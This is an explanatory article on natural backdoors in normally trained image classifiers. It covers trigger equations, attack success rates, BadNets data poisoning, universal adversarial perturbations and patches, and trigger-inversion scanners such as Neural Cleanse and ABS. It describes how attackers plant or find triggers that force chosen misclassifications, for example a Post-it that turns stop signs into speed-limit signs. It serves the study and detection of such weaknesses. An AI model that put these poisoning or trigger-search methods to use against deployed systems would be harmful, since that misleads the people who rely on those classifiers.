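# Natural backdoors in clean image classifiers

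## What is a natural backdoor?

A natural backdoor is a weakness that nobody planted in an image classifier, which developers trained in the ordinary way on data that nobody had tampered with. Someone can exploit it by making the same fixed change, called a trigger, to different pictures, and the classifier will assign most of them to a class that person chose. The trigger is often just a small patch of pixels pasted over part of the picture. The word "backdoor" comes from computer security, and machine learning researchers first used it for weaknesses that an attacker plants in a model during training.

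Tao, Cheng and colleagues give a simple example in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Annual Computer Security Applications Conference, 2024). They tested a version of VGG16, a widely used image classifier, that anyone can download from the official website of PyTorch, a deep learning library. The model sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large public set of labelled pictures. Using an automated search, they found a patch that changes about 0.9% of the image, roughly as many pixels as a 22-by-22 square in a 224-by-224 picture. With the patch, the model put 93.82% of the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set into the same class, compared with about 0.1% expected from random guessing.

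Tao and colleagues compare this patch with one that an attacker planted in another ImageNet model by tampering with its training data. The planted patch covers 4.6% of the image, about 48 by 48 pixels, which is nearly five times the area of the natural one. They conclude that the natural backdoor is easier to exploit. That seems fair for this pair based on size, but an attacker can choose a planted trigger's size and may have had no reason to choose a small one.

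### Classifiers, data poisoning and BadNets

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. It computes the logits through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a set of numbers called weights, adds a constant, and passes the result through a non-linear function. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the model's answer is the class with the highest probability.

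Training is the process of finding good weights. A loss function measures how far the model's output lies from the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, so the loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The training algorithm looks for the weights Θ that make the total loss over the training pictures x₁, x₂, … with labels z₁, z₂, … as small as it can:

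Θ* = arg min Σ L(F_Θ(xᵢ), zᵢ)

The sum includes only pictures in the training set, so it does not directly constrain what the model does with a picture unlike any of them, such as a photograph of a cat with an odd square in the corner.

An attacker who can add pictures to the training set can exploit the same procedure in an attack called data poisoning. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the standard example. In its scenario, a customer pays an outside firm to train a model, then checks the model's accuracy on a private set of pictures. The dishonest firm copies some of the training pictures, adds a trigger to each copy, gives the copies a false label, and trains the model on the enlarged set.

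Their first test used MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. One of their triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original pictures. They tried all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. On ordinary pictures, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained model, and the backdoored model gave the false label to at least 99.91% of the pictures with the bright pixel. The customer's accuracy check would not reveal the backdoor, because none of the customer's pictures contain the trigger. One pixel out of 784 is about 0.13% of the image, a smaller share than the VGG16 patch covers, so natural triggers are not always smaller than planted ones.

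Gu and colleagues then used photographs of American traffic signs. Their triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The three poisoned models classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs bearing the trigger as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on ordinary signs stayed within three percentage points of the clean model's 90.0%. When the team stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

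The same experiments show that an arbitrary sticker disturbs a clean model, but only a little. With the yellow square on the signs, the clean network's average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. The accuracy of a network trained on poisoned data to mislabel such signs at random fell to 1.3%.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found something similar with newer traffic-sign models in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the closing account of a US intelligence research programme on planted backdoors. Patches of plain black or random noise had no effect in the background of the picture, whatever their size. A black patch on the sign sometimes worked. Patches whose content the team had optimised against the model worked best everywhere, though the team judged them weaker than planted triggers, which almost never failed. A natural trigger is therefore a particular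 pattern that someone has to look for, rather than any odd-looking square.

### The trigger as an equation

Planted and natural patches have the same mathematical form. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, the preprint of the study that found the VGG16 patch, write it as follows:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

Here x is the original image, x′ is the image with the trigger, and ⊙ is multiplication at each position separately. The pattern δ holds the new pixel values. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each position, which sets how much of the original pixel the pattern replaces. If a pixel has the value 200 and the pattern has the value 50 at that position, a mask value of 0 leaves the pixel at 200, a value of 1 changes it to 50, and a value of 0.2 changes it to 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 50 = 170.

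For a patch, the mask is 0 nearly everywhere, and the trigger size is the share of positions where the mask is not 0, about 0.9% in the VGG16 case. A mask of 0.2 across the whole picture instead gives a faint overlay that changes every pixel slightly. Counting pixels is of little use for a trigger like that, so its size has to be measured another way.

The mask and the pattern may also depend on the picture. Tao and colleagues found such a trigger in a clean DenseNet-161, another standard ImageNet model. A fixed rule computes a new pattern and location for each picture, and the result covers 6% of the image. The trigger made the model assign every cat picture they tested to a bird class. Researchers call a trigger "fixed" when the rule is the same for every picture, even if the pixels differ. Some triggers do not fit the equation, such as a photographic filter that shifts the colours and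 texture of the whole scene.

To inject a backdoor, an attacker picks m and δ in the equation first, then trains the weights until the model responds to them. Someone exploiting a natural backdoor instead searches for an m and δ that work with the weights the model already has. They have to use whatever pattern the model happens to respond to, so they have less control over the trigger's appearance than a poisoner, who can choose a flower or a Post-it note because it will pass unnoticed in the street.

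### Attack success rate, universal and label-specific triggers

The 93.82% for VGG16 is an attack success rate (ASR), the usual measure of a trigger. ASR is the share of tested pictures with the trigger that the model assigns to the target class, which is the class the attacker wants.

A universal trigger is meant to make the classifier label pictures of every class as the target class. A label-specific trigger only has to do this for pictures of one class, the victim class. Tao and colleagues compute a universal trigger's attack success rate (ASR) over the whole test set and a label-specific trigger's ASR over all test pictures of the victim class.

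Measuring ASR on the whole test set raises the score because the set includes pictures that already belong to the target class. With 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, these pictures add only about a tenth of a percentage point. But much of the research uses CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, so a trigger that did nothing would still score about 10%. An ASR of 50% on CIFAR-10 is well above that baseline, but less impressive than the same figure on ImageNet.

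### Four conditions

Tao and colleagues use four conditions to formally define a backdoor. Here, f is the model, g is the trigger, and g(x) is the picture x with the trigger applied.

The first condition is functionality, which means the model must perform well on its task. Formally, the average loss of f(x) against the correct label y is at most some small number η. This excludes a broken model that puts every picture in one class, because any trigger would seem to work on it.

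The second and third conditions, exploitability and uniformity, share one formula. Over pictures x of the victim class, with y_t for the target class,

average of L(f(g(x)), y_t) ≤ τ

where τ is again small. Exploitability means that the trigger leads to the intended wrong class. Uniformity means that one and the same trigger does so for most of the victim's pictures. For a universal trigger the average runs over all classes instead.

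A low average loss guarantees a high ASR. If the model does not predict the target class for a picture, the target's probability is at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss on that picture is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the average loss is 0.1, such failures can make up at most 0.1/0.69 of the pictures, or about 14%, so the ASR is at least about 86%. The reverse does not hold, because a few confident failures can raise the average loss of a trigger that works on nearly every picture.

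A backdoor uses the same trigger on every picture, whereas most adversarial examples are pictures with tiny changes that an attacker computes separately for each one. A related attack, the universal adversarial perturbation, applies a single faint change to all pictures. In 2017, Gu and colleagues described adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models" and contrasted them with their own planted backdoors. Natural backdoors are also bugs in non-malicious models, but an attacker can use them like planted backdoors.

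The fourth condition, stable human perception, is that applying the trigger should not change what a person takes the picture to show. This is looser than the usual requirement for adversarial examples, that people not notice the change. People can see a yellow square on a stop sign, for example, but they still recognize the sign. Without such a condition, the definition would cover any model, since replacing a whole cat picture with a picture of a bird would count as applying a trigger.

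The formal version of the fourth condition uses a "human function" that classifies pictures as a person would. No such function exists in a form that a computer could evaluate thousands of times during a search, so Tao and colleagues put a distance in its place:

Φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) ≤ β

The function h turns a picture into the representation to be compared, Φ measures the distance between two such representations, and β is the largest distance allowed. For a patch, h leaves the picture unchanged and Φ counts the changed pixels. For a photographic filter, h can extract the mean and standard deviation of the pixel values, which roughly summarize the picture's style, and Φ is the straight-line distance between two summaries. The assumption is that a picture that has moved only a short distance still looks like the same thing to a person.

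How well the assumption holds depends on β. Tao and colleagues accept a natural trigger as valid if it is no larger than the corresponding injected trigger in the earlier literature. This allows a fair comparison between the two, but it makes the condition on human perception depend on the sizes earlier attackers chose. That seems harmless for small patches but is harder to defend for the "composite" trigger, which replaces half of the picture with half of a picture from another class. The bound allows it because the injected version also covers 50% of the picture. A person shown an image that is half cat and half aeroplane might well not say "cat", and Tao and colleagues themselves call it unsurprising that this trigger succeeds almost every time. Counts of natural backdoors that include the composite type are therefore more generous than counts of small patches.

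The thresholds η, τ and β have no universal values, so whether a model has a natural backdoor depends partly on the values chosen. A patch that changes the predicted class of 94% of images qualifies under any reasonable choice, but one that changes 40% might not.

The four conditions don't depend on how the backdoor got there. Tao and colleagues intended this, by analogy with ordinary software, where a flaw counts as a security hole whether a programmer added it deliberately or by mistake. They call a backdoor injected if an adversary tampered with the data or the training, and natural (or "inherent", the word they switched to in 2024) if it exists in a clean model.

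### What the attacker needs

An attacker who exploits a natural backdoor doesn't have to control the training or slip pictures into the training set, as the BadNets attacker does. Tao and colleagues assume access to the finished model, which is often easy to get because many classifiers are free to download, and to a small number of pictures. For most trigger types, they searched with 300 pictures for ImageNet models and 100 for CIFAR-10 models. For triggers that vary from picture to picture, they used 2,000 for ImageNet and 5,000 for CIFAR-10.

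Keeping a model private reduces the risk from natural backdoors but may not eliminate it. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies natural backdoors in language models that process computer code. It also considers an attacker who cannot inspect the target model, and instead trains a substitute to imitate it and looks for triggers in the substitute.

The attacker must still get the trigger into the picture before the classifier processes it. This is trivial for someone who submits edited image files, the setting to which the VGG16 result applies, but much harder for someone who has to put an object in front of a camera. Reese and colleagues point out that a patch in the background of a real scene has to fit the scene's geometry, unlike a patch in pixel space.

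### Other meanings of "natural"

Researchers have not settled on a term. Reese and colleagues prefer "natural vulnerabilities" to "natural trojans" ("trojan" is another name for a backdoor), arguing that "trojan" implies an intent to manipulate. Their definition is also wider, covering any input feature that can be altered to change the model's answer without changing the true class, whether or not an attacker chose the new answer. They give the example of a model that classifies aerial photographs and has learned to associate football pitches with schools. Building a pitch on a military base could then hide the base from the model.

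Chen and colleagues define "natural backdoor" more narrowly than Tao and colleagues. They require the trigger's effect to come from chance correlations in the training data between an ordinary feature and a label, which the model learned as a shortcut. Tao and colleagues' four conditions don't specify a cause, so they can include a patch that works for reasons nobody has yet identified. The broader definition is more useful for image classifiers because researchers can establish that a backdoor exists before determining where it came from.

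A third usage concerns a different phenomenon. In *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, a paper from the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues use "natural backdoor" for everyday objects that already appear in public image collections alongside objects of other classes. They wanted to make it easier to study attacks whose trigger is a physical object. An earlier study of such attacks, on face recognition, had needed more than 3,000 purpose-made photographs, which took months to collect.

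One method for finding natural backdoors represents a dataset as a network. Each kind of object is a node, and two nodes are linked if the objects appear in the same picture. An object with many links is a good candidate trigger. Open Images, for example, is a large collection in which each picture is labeled with all the objects it shows. Jeans are a good candidate there because they appear with skateboards, guitars, motorcycles and other objects.

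At this stage, no model has a backdoor. To create one, the experimenter gives a false label to the pictures that contain the candidate, then trains a model on them together with correctly labelled pictures that lack it. For instance, relabelling every picture of a table with a pencil on it as "chair" makes the pencil a trigger. The objects and photographs are natural, but the false labels are data poisoning of the same kind as in BadNets, so the backdoors that Wenger and colleagues produce are injected.

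## Is a natural backdoor different from a universal adversarial perturbation?

Natural backdoors triggered by small patches differ little from universal adversarial perturbations. Years before Tao and colleagues' study, other researchers had shown that one fixed change can mislead a clean classifier on most pictures, and that an attacker can choose which wrong class it predicts. They called such changes universal adversarial perturbations or adversarial patches. Tao and colleagues argue that natural backdoors are a separate and broader idea. Their argument is weak for patches but stronger for triggers such as photographic filters.

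### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The method resembles training, except that the pictures change and the weights stay fixed. The attacker adjusts the pixels step by step, each time in the direction that most raises the score of the class they want. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, write the traditional version as a search for the altered picture x̂ that solves

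maximise log P(ŷ | x̂), subject to ‖x̂ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, ŷ is the target class, P is the model's probability for that class, and ε is a small limit. The symbol ‖·‖∞ is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Researchers also use the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ0 norm, which is the number of changed values. If three values change by 3, −4 and 0, the ℓ∞ norm is 4, the ℓ2 norm is 5 and the ℓ0 norm is 2. A patch has a small ℓ0 norm but often a large ℓ∞ norm, because it can turn a black pixel white.

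An attack is easier when it is untargeted, meaning that any wrong class counts as success. Brown and colleagues cite an untargeted attack that misled the model on most CIFAR-10 pictures by changing one pixel in each, about 0.1% of a 32-by-32 image, but the attacker had to work out the pixel separately for each picture.

### Universal adversarial perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single change v that an attacker could add to any picture. Writing k(x) for the label the network gives to picture x, they required

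‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ and P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

The first condition limits the size of v under a chosen norm. The second requires v to change the label of at least a fraction 1 − δ of all images when added to them. Neither condition specifies a target class.

Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of pictures one at a time. If adding the current v already changes a picture's label, it moves on. Otherwise it computes the smallest extra change that would push the picture into another class, and adds that change to v. If v is now over the size limit, the algorithm cuts every excessive value back to the maximum under the ℓ∞ norm, or shrinks all of v in proportion under the ℓ2 norm. A correction for one picture can undo the effect on an earlier one, so the algorithm repeats its passes through the set until v changes enough labels.

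The team computed v from 10,000 ImageNet training pictures and tested it on the 50,000 validation pictures. They set the limit at 10 for the ℓ∞ norm and 2,000 for the ℓ2 norm. An average validation picture has an ℓ∞ norm of about 250 and an ℓ2 norm of about 50,000, so each limit is about 4% of the picture's norm. For a 224-by-224 colour picture, an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 means a typical change of about 5 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that people can often barely see a 4% distortion, which is why the inventors called their perturbations "quasi-imperceptible".

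The table gives the fooling ratio, the share of validation pictures whose label changed.

| Network | ℓ2 limit of 2,000 | ℓ∞ limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

A fooling ratio counts changes to any other label, while an ASR counts only changes to the target class. The 78.3% fooling ratio for VGG-16 is therefore not directly comparable to the 93.82% ASR of the natural patch trigger in the same architecture.

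Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used only 500 pictures, one for every two classes, to compute a perturbation that changed GoogLeNet's labels for more than 30% of the validation pictures. Shuffling the 500 pictures produced a quite different perturbation that also worked. Perturbations computed for one network carried over to others, with fooling ratios between 39.2% and 74.0%, so an attacker could have some success against a network they had never inspected.

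Although the algorithm does not aim for a particular label, the wrong labels it produced were far from random. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from one class to another whenever the perturbation moved most pictures of the first class into the second. The arrows formed separate clusters, and nearly all the arrows in each cluster pointed to the same class. The team called these classes "dominant labels" and suggested that they occupy large regions of the space of possible images. An untargeted perturbation can therefore act somewhat like a set of label-specific triggers, except that the attacker does not choose the labels.

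### Adversarial patches

Brown and colleagues gave the attacker that choice, and also gave up on hiding the change. Their patch replaces part of the picture completely, and they optimise it to produce one chosen class wherever it appears. The patch p̂ solves

p̂ = arg max average of log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))

where A pastes the patch p onto picture x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of scale. The average runs over many pictures, locations and transformations. Since the cross-entropy loss is the negative of this log probability, making the average as high as possible is the same as making the average loss for the target class as low as possible. That loss is the one in the exploitability and uniformity conditions for a natural backdoor.

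The experiments used five ImageNet models: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. In one test the team optimised a single patch against all five together, and in another against one model alone. To imitate an attacker without access to the model under attack, they also optimised a patch on four of the models and tried it on the fifth. As a control they pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster, the target class. They measured success at several patch sizes, using 400 random test pictures for each size and putting the patch in a random place.

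The optimised patches did far better than the real toaster. But they had to be considerably larger than the changes needed to mislead a model on one picture, at one location, without aiming for a particular class. Their sizes are also hard to compare with the 0.9% trigger for VGG16, because Tao and colleagues keep a patch trigger in the same place on every picture. They say that placing a pattern at random is generally harder, so their patch is probably small partly because they set an easier problem.

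Brown and colleagues then printed a patch as a sticker. They photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and VGG16 labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added the sticker, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. This demonstration used a model they had also used to make the patch, and it did not measure a success rate. The patch had some effect on another company's phone app, but only when the patch filled a large part of the picture. The team had not adjusted the patch's colours for printing, which they thought might partly explain the weaker effect.

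They also made a patch that looked like a tie-dyed peace sign, and it kept much of its effectiveness. Someone exploiting a clean model can therefore partly control what the trigger looks like.

### Universal attacks on transformers and image-text models

These early studies all used convolutional networks, which pass small filters across the picture. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which cut the picture into squares and compute how each square relates to the others. Many also build on CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, and training brings the lists for a picture and its caption close together. To classify a picture, the system picks the class name whose list is closest to the picture's.

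Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, computed universal perturbations for such encoders. Their untargeted version makes the encoder's output for the altered picture as different as possible from its output for the original. The targeted version brings the altered picture's output close to the output for a text the attacker writes, so the target can be any description rather than a class from a fixed list. The ℓ∞ limit was 12 on the 0-to-255 scale, slightly looser than the limit of 10 in the 2016 work.

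They assumed an attacker who cannot see the target model but can download many similar ones to use as substitutes. At each step, the algorithm picks a few substitutes, favouring those it has rarely picked before and those the current perturbation misleads least. When there are 64 substitutes, it picks 16 at a time. They tested the finished perturbation on nine CLIP encoders that were not among the substitutes.

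Huang and colleagues also report an "attack success rate", but they define it as the relative fall in the model's score. On ImageNet the average was 63.4%, so an encoder that normally gets 70% of pictures right would get about 26% right under an average attack. The average over eight datasets was 75.6%, compared with 51.6% for the best earlier method. Most of the gain seems to come from having many substitutes. The average rose from 48.4% with one substitute to 69.2% with 16, and it was still 66.9% when the method picked among the 16 at random.

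Transformers did not remove the weakness, though they did resist perturbations computed on convolutional encoders. Perturbations computed on transformers worked against both kinds.

The same perturbations also affected four models that take a picture and produce text, but the effect varied more. On a standard captioning test, BLIP2's score fell by 64.1% and MiniGPT-4's by 28.6%. On VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs taken by blind people, MiniGPT-4's score fell by only 4.0%. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are poor evidence about the newest commercial systems.

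These scores measure untargeted damage, so they do not count natural backdoors. The targeted version, which Huang and colleagues call a targeted universal adversarial perturbation, is closer to a natural backdoor. They show examples in which it steers a model towards the attacker's text, and a perturbation that did so for most pictures would meet the conditions for a natural backdoor. They also treat a patch as a way of limiting the perturbation, alongside the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, so their use of the term is much broader than the one Tao and colleagues criticise.

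### The case for a separate concept

In the 2022 preprint, Tao and colleagues grant that natural backdoors and universal perturbations have much in common, since both are weaknesses that an attacker can exploit in a normally trained model, and both apply one change to many images. But they say that a universal perturbation has no target class, must stay within an ℓ∞ limit, and changes pixels directly, while a backdoor has a target class and may take other forms, such as a patch, a warp that bends the image, or a filter that changes its style. They conclude that the concept of a universal perturbation is too narrow to describe either injected or natural backdoors.

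It is fair to call the 2016 algorithm untargeted, but later research added targets. The patch that Brown and colleagues made in 2017 had one. Tao and colleagues call universal perturbations untargeted, but in the same sentence they cite a 2020 paper by Benz and colleagues titled *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. By then researchers had also made universal perturbations that disturb some classes and leave the rest largely unaffected, which is part of what a label-specific trigger has to do.

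The ℓ∞ limit does not separate the two ideas either. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues stated their definition for a whole family of norms and reported results for ℓ2 as well as ℓ∞. Meanwhile, Tao and colleagues themselves use the ℓ∞ norm to measure some backdoors, including the "blend" trigger, which lays a faint pattern over the whole picture. With a mask of 0.2, their trigger equation becomes

x′ = 0.8x + 0.2δ = x + 0.2(δ − x)

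Applying the blend trigger is almost the same as adding a universal perturbation v to an image x, except that it also fades the original image by a fifth. The main difference is that the blend trigger is stronger: it can change a pixel value by up to 51, about five times the limit of 10 in the 2016 experiments.

For patches the match is closer still. In the workshop version of their paper, Brown and colleagues write the altered picture as

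t(m ⊙ z) + t(1 − m) ⊙ x

where z is the patch, m is a mask of zeros and ones, and t moves or rotates the patch. If t leaves the patch where it is, this becomes m ⊙ z + (1 − m) ⊙ x, which is the trigger equation for a natural backdoor with z in place of δ. The formula, the target and the loss are the same, and so is the kind of model, since neither team tampered with the training. A natural patch backdoor is in substance a targeted universal adversarial patch.

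Tao and colleagues tested an existing method that proves a model's answers correct despite any universal perturbation within an ℓ∞ limit. It could give this guarantee for 66% of pictures on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10, but for none of the pictures carrying a natural patch trigger. The result shows that protection against faint changes does not extend to patches. It does not distinguish natural backdoors from adversarial patches, because adversarial patches also exceed the ℓ∞ limit. Brown and colleagues had warned in 2017 that defences built for small perturbations might fail against their patch for this reason.

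### Filters, size limits and scanners

The argument about other forms of trigger is better, but Tao and colleagues' examples (the patch, the warp and the composite trigger) give it little support. The patch was already known, and the composite trigger covers half of the image. The warp mostly failed in clean models, with an average ASR of 31.5% over 20 CIFAR-10 models, against a baseline of about 10%. Tao and colleagues themselves conclude that natural backdoors of this type do not occur.

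Style triggers make the case more convincingly. One injected attack, DFST, gives pictures the look of a scene at sunrise. To find natural counterparts, Tao and colleagues use a trigger of the form

g(x) = Decoder(conv(Encoder(x)))

The encoder turns the picture into abstract features, a single adjustable layer recombines them, and the decoder turns the result back into a picture. Every picture goes through the same transformation, but the pixel changes depend on its content, so no single v could reproduce them. Such a trigger therefore fits neither the 2016 definition nor that of an adversarial patch. On the same 20 models, natural triggers modelled on DFST reached an average ASR of 89.8%.

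The size limit is also new, though it changes the standard a perturbation must meet and does not identify a different mechanism. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose limits that would make the change hard to see. Brown and colleagues set no maximum size for their patch and measured how well each size worked. Tao and colleagues require a natural trigger to be no larger than its injected counterpart, so they can ask whether an attacker would gain anything by poisoning the model. A patch that covered a third of the picture could work well as an adversarial patch, but it would be little help in answering that question.

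The word "backdoor" matters most to people who inspect models for tampering. They use scanners to search for a small pattern that makes a model assign many pictures to one class, and they treat finding one as a sign that somebody planted it. A researcher who studies robustness would see the 0.9% patch for VGG16 as another adversarial patch, but a scanner that finds it may report a model trained on clean data as poisoned.

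## How does a scanner find a trigger in a clean model?

Scanners find triggers by trigger inversion. As in the search for an adversarial example, the model's weights stay fixed, but an optimisation algorithm adjusts a single trigger for a set of clean pictures until the model assigns most of them to a chosen class. Researchers designed the method to recover triggers that attackers had planted, but it also runs on clean models.

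### Trigger inversion and *Neural Cleanse*

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 paper on planted backdoors, start from the idea that a classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class. Moving every picture into the region of class t normally takes a large change. A planted trigger opens a shortcut, because adding it is enough to move any picture into that region. The smallest change that moves every picture to class t can therefore be no larger than the trigger:

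δ(all → t) ≤ |T_t|

Here |T_t| is the size of the trigger, and δ(all → t) is the size of the smallest change that works on every picture. Wang and colleagues count something as a backdoor only if somebody trained it into the model. But the inequality holds for any trigger that works, so a search for the smallest change can also find a natural trigger.

The scanner picks a target class and collects some clean pictures, which come from every class for a universal trigger and only from the victim class for a label-specific trigger. The scanner then fills the mask m and the pattern δ with random starting values. In *Neural Cleanse*, the mask has one value for each pixel, and the pattern has three, for red, green and blue. The search therefore adjusts about 200,000 numbers for a 224-by-224 picture.

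At each step, the scanner applies the current trigger to the pictures, runs them through the model and computes the cross-entropy loss, treating the target class as the correct answer. It also computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change as each mask or pattern value increased. It then moves every value a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A scan often takes hundreds of these steps.

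With nothing to hold it back, this procedure could simply paint over the whole picture. *Neural Cleanse* prevents that by adding a penalty on the size of the mask. The full objective is

minimise over m and δ: Σ L(f(x′), y_t) + λ‖m‖₁

where x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ is the picture with the trigger, y_t is the target class and the sum runs over the clean pictures. The term ‖m‖₁ is the sum of all the mask values, and λ is the price of each unit of mask. If λ is too high, the search returns a tiny trigger that fails on most pictures. If λ is too low, it returns a large trigger that works.

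The best weight on trigger size, λ, differs from model to model, so *Neural Cleanse* adjusts it during the search. It raises λ to shrink the trigger as long as enough images are still classified as the target class, and lowers λ when too few are. It then returns the smallest trigger it found that met the required success rate.

*Neural Cleanse* repeats the search with every class as the target and compares the sizes of the resulting triggers to judge whether somebody tampered with the model. A full scan for universal triggers takes 10 searches on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. Label-specific triggers need a search for every ordered pair of classes, or 90 searches on CIFAR-10 and 999,000 on ImageNet.

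### A toy example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the penalty balances trigger size against attack success rate. A linear classifier has two classes, victim and target. A picture's margin is its victim logit minus its target logit, so the classifier chooses the target class when the margin is below zero. The margins of the victim pictures are spread evenly from 1 to 3. Each picture has several dark pixels, and switching on any one of them lowers the margin by 0.9. No other pixel affects the margin.

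Two pixels lower every margin by 1.8, so the margins run from −0.8 to 1.2 and 40% are below zero. Three pixels flip 85% of the pictures, and four flip all of them. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss of a picture is ln(1 + e^margin). The table gives the average loss for each number of pixels, then the total after adding a penalty of λ per pixel.

| Pixels switched on | ASR | Average loss | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 0.3 | Total, λ = 0.1 |
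|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.14 | 2.14 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 1 | 0% | 1.42 | 1.92 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.84 | 1.84 | 1.44 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 85% | 0.44 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.21 | 2.21 | 1.41 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.09 | 2.59 | 1.59 | 0.59 |

Suppose the scanner requires an ASR of 90%. It starts with λ at 0.5, where the optimal trigger has two pixels and flips too few pictures. It lowers λ to 0.3, where the optimal trigger has three pixels and still flips too few, and then to 0.1, where it has five pixels and flips every picture. The scanner then raises λ to 0.2 and finds a four-pixel trigger that meets the requirement. A scanner that required only 80% would have stopped at three pixels. A trigger's size therefore means little without the success rate the scanner required.

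The first pixel flips no pictures, but it lowers the average loss from 2.14 to 1.42. The loss falls as pictures approach the boundary between classes, even before any cross it, so scanners minimise the loss instead of maximising the ASR directly.

A search can also overstate a trigger's ASR. In the example, if the scanner's sample contained only pictures with margins from 1 to 2.5, a three-pixel trigger would flip all of them but only 85% of the whole class. The ASR therefore has to be measured on pictures that the search did not use.

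The other problem is that mask values can be fractions. Switching on eight pixels at half strength lowers the margin by 8 × 0.45 = 3.6, as much as switching on four at full strength. The mask values add up to 4 in both cases, so the penalty is the same, although one trigger changes twice as many pixels as the other.

### ABS and single neurons

Unlike the toy classifier's loss, a deep network's loss has many local minima. These are triggers that no small adjustment improves, although a better trigger exists elsewhere. The trigger that the search finds depends partly on its random starting values.

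In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) planted a yellow rectangle as the trigger for the class "airplane" in a VGG19 model trained on CIFAR-10, then ran *Neural Cleanse* on the model. About 60% of the runs produced a pattern close to the rectangle, and the rest produced one that looked more like a wing. For the class "deer", which had no planted trigger, *Neural Cleanse* produced a pattern that looked like antlers.

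Their own scanner, ABS, looks inside the network for a better place to start. ABS stands for "artificial brain stimulation", after applying electric current to brain cells to study what they do. A neuron here is one of the numbers a layer computes, and its activation is that number's value for a given picture. ABS runs a clean picture through the network up to some layer, then replaces one neuron's activation with several other values in turn. For each value, it computes the remaining layers and records the logits. Tracing exactly how the logits depend on each neuron would take too long, so ABS samples a limited number of values.

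ABS treats a neuron as a candidate if raising its activation makes the same class score far above the others, whatever the image. It then inverts a trigger much as *Neural Cleanse* does, except that it searches for a mask and pattern that strongly activate the candidate neuron. A later version, written for a competition in detecting planted backdoors, also rewards a high logit for the target class.

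The inversion is necessary because a suspicious neuron may have nothing to do with an attacker. A neuron that responds to antlers may well raise the logit for "deer" on every picture. Setting its activation by hand does not prove that a small patch of pixels could do the same. ABS reports a backdoor only if it can produce a trigger that consistently makes the model classify pictures of other classes as the target class. Liu and colleagues intended this test to separate tampered neurons from ordinary ones that represent a strong feature. A natural backdoor arises when an ordinary neuron passes the test.

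ABS needs very few pictures because its search starts from a particular neuron. Liu and colleagues report detection rates above 90% in most of their tests with one picture per class. *Neural Cleanse* depends much more on how many pictures it has. It detected about 67% of CIFAR-10 models with planted triggers covering 6% of the picture when it had all 50,000 training pictures, and 20% when it had ten. These rates are for planted backdoors, but a small sample also makes it harder to find a natural trigger that works on new pictures.

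The main weakness of ABS for clean models is its assumption that a single neuron can raise the target class's score. Poisoning may well create such a neuron, since the model has to learn a strong link between one pattern and one label. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee one, and a natural trigger might work by slightly raising the activation of dozens of neurons. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail in new settings. ABS could stimulate groups of neurons instead, but a layer with 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs to test and far more groups of three or four.

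### Why a mask makes the search harder

Tao, Shen and colleagues argue in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (CVPR 2022) that the mask causes much of the trouble. Several of them also worked on the main study of natural backdoors, where their method appears as DualTanh in the 2022 version and Pixel in the 2024 version.

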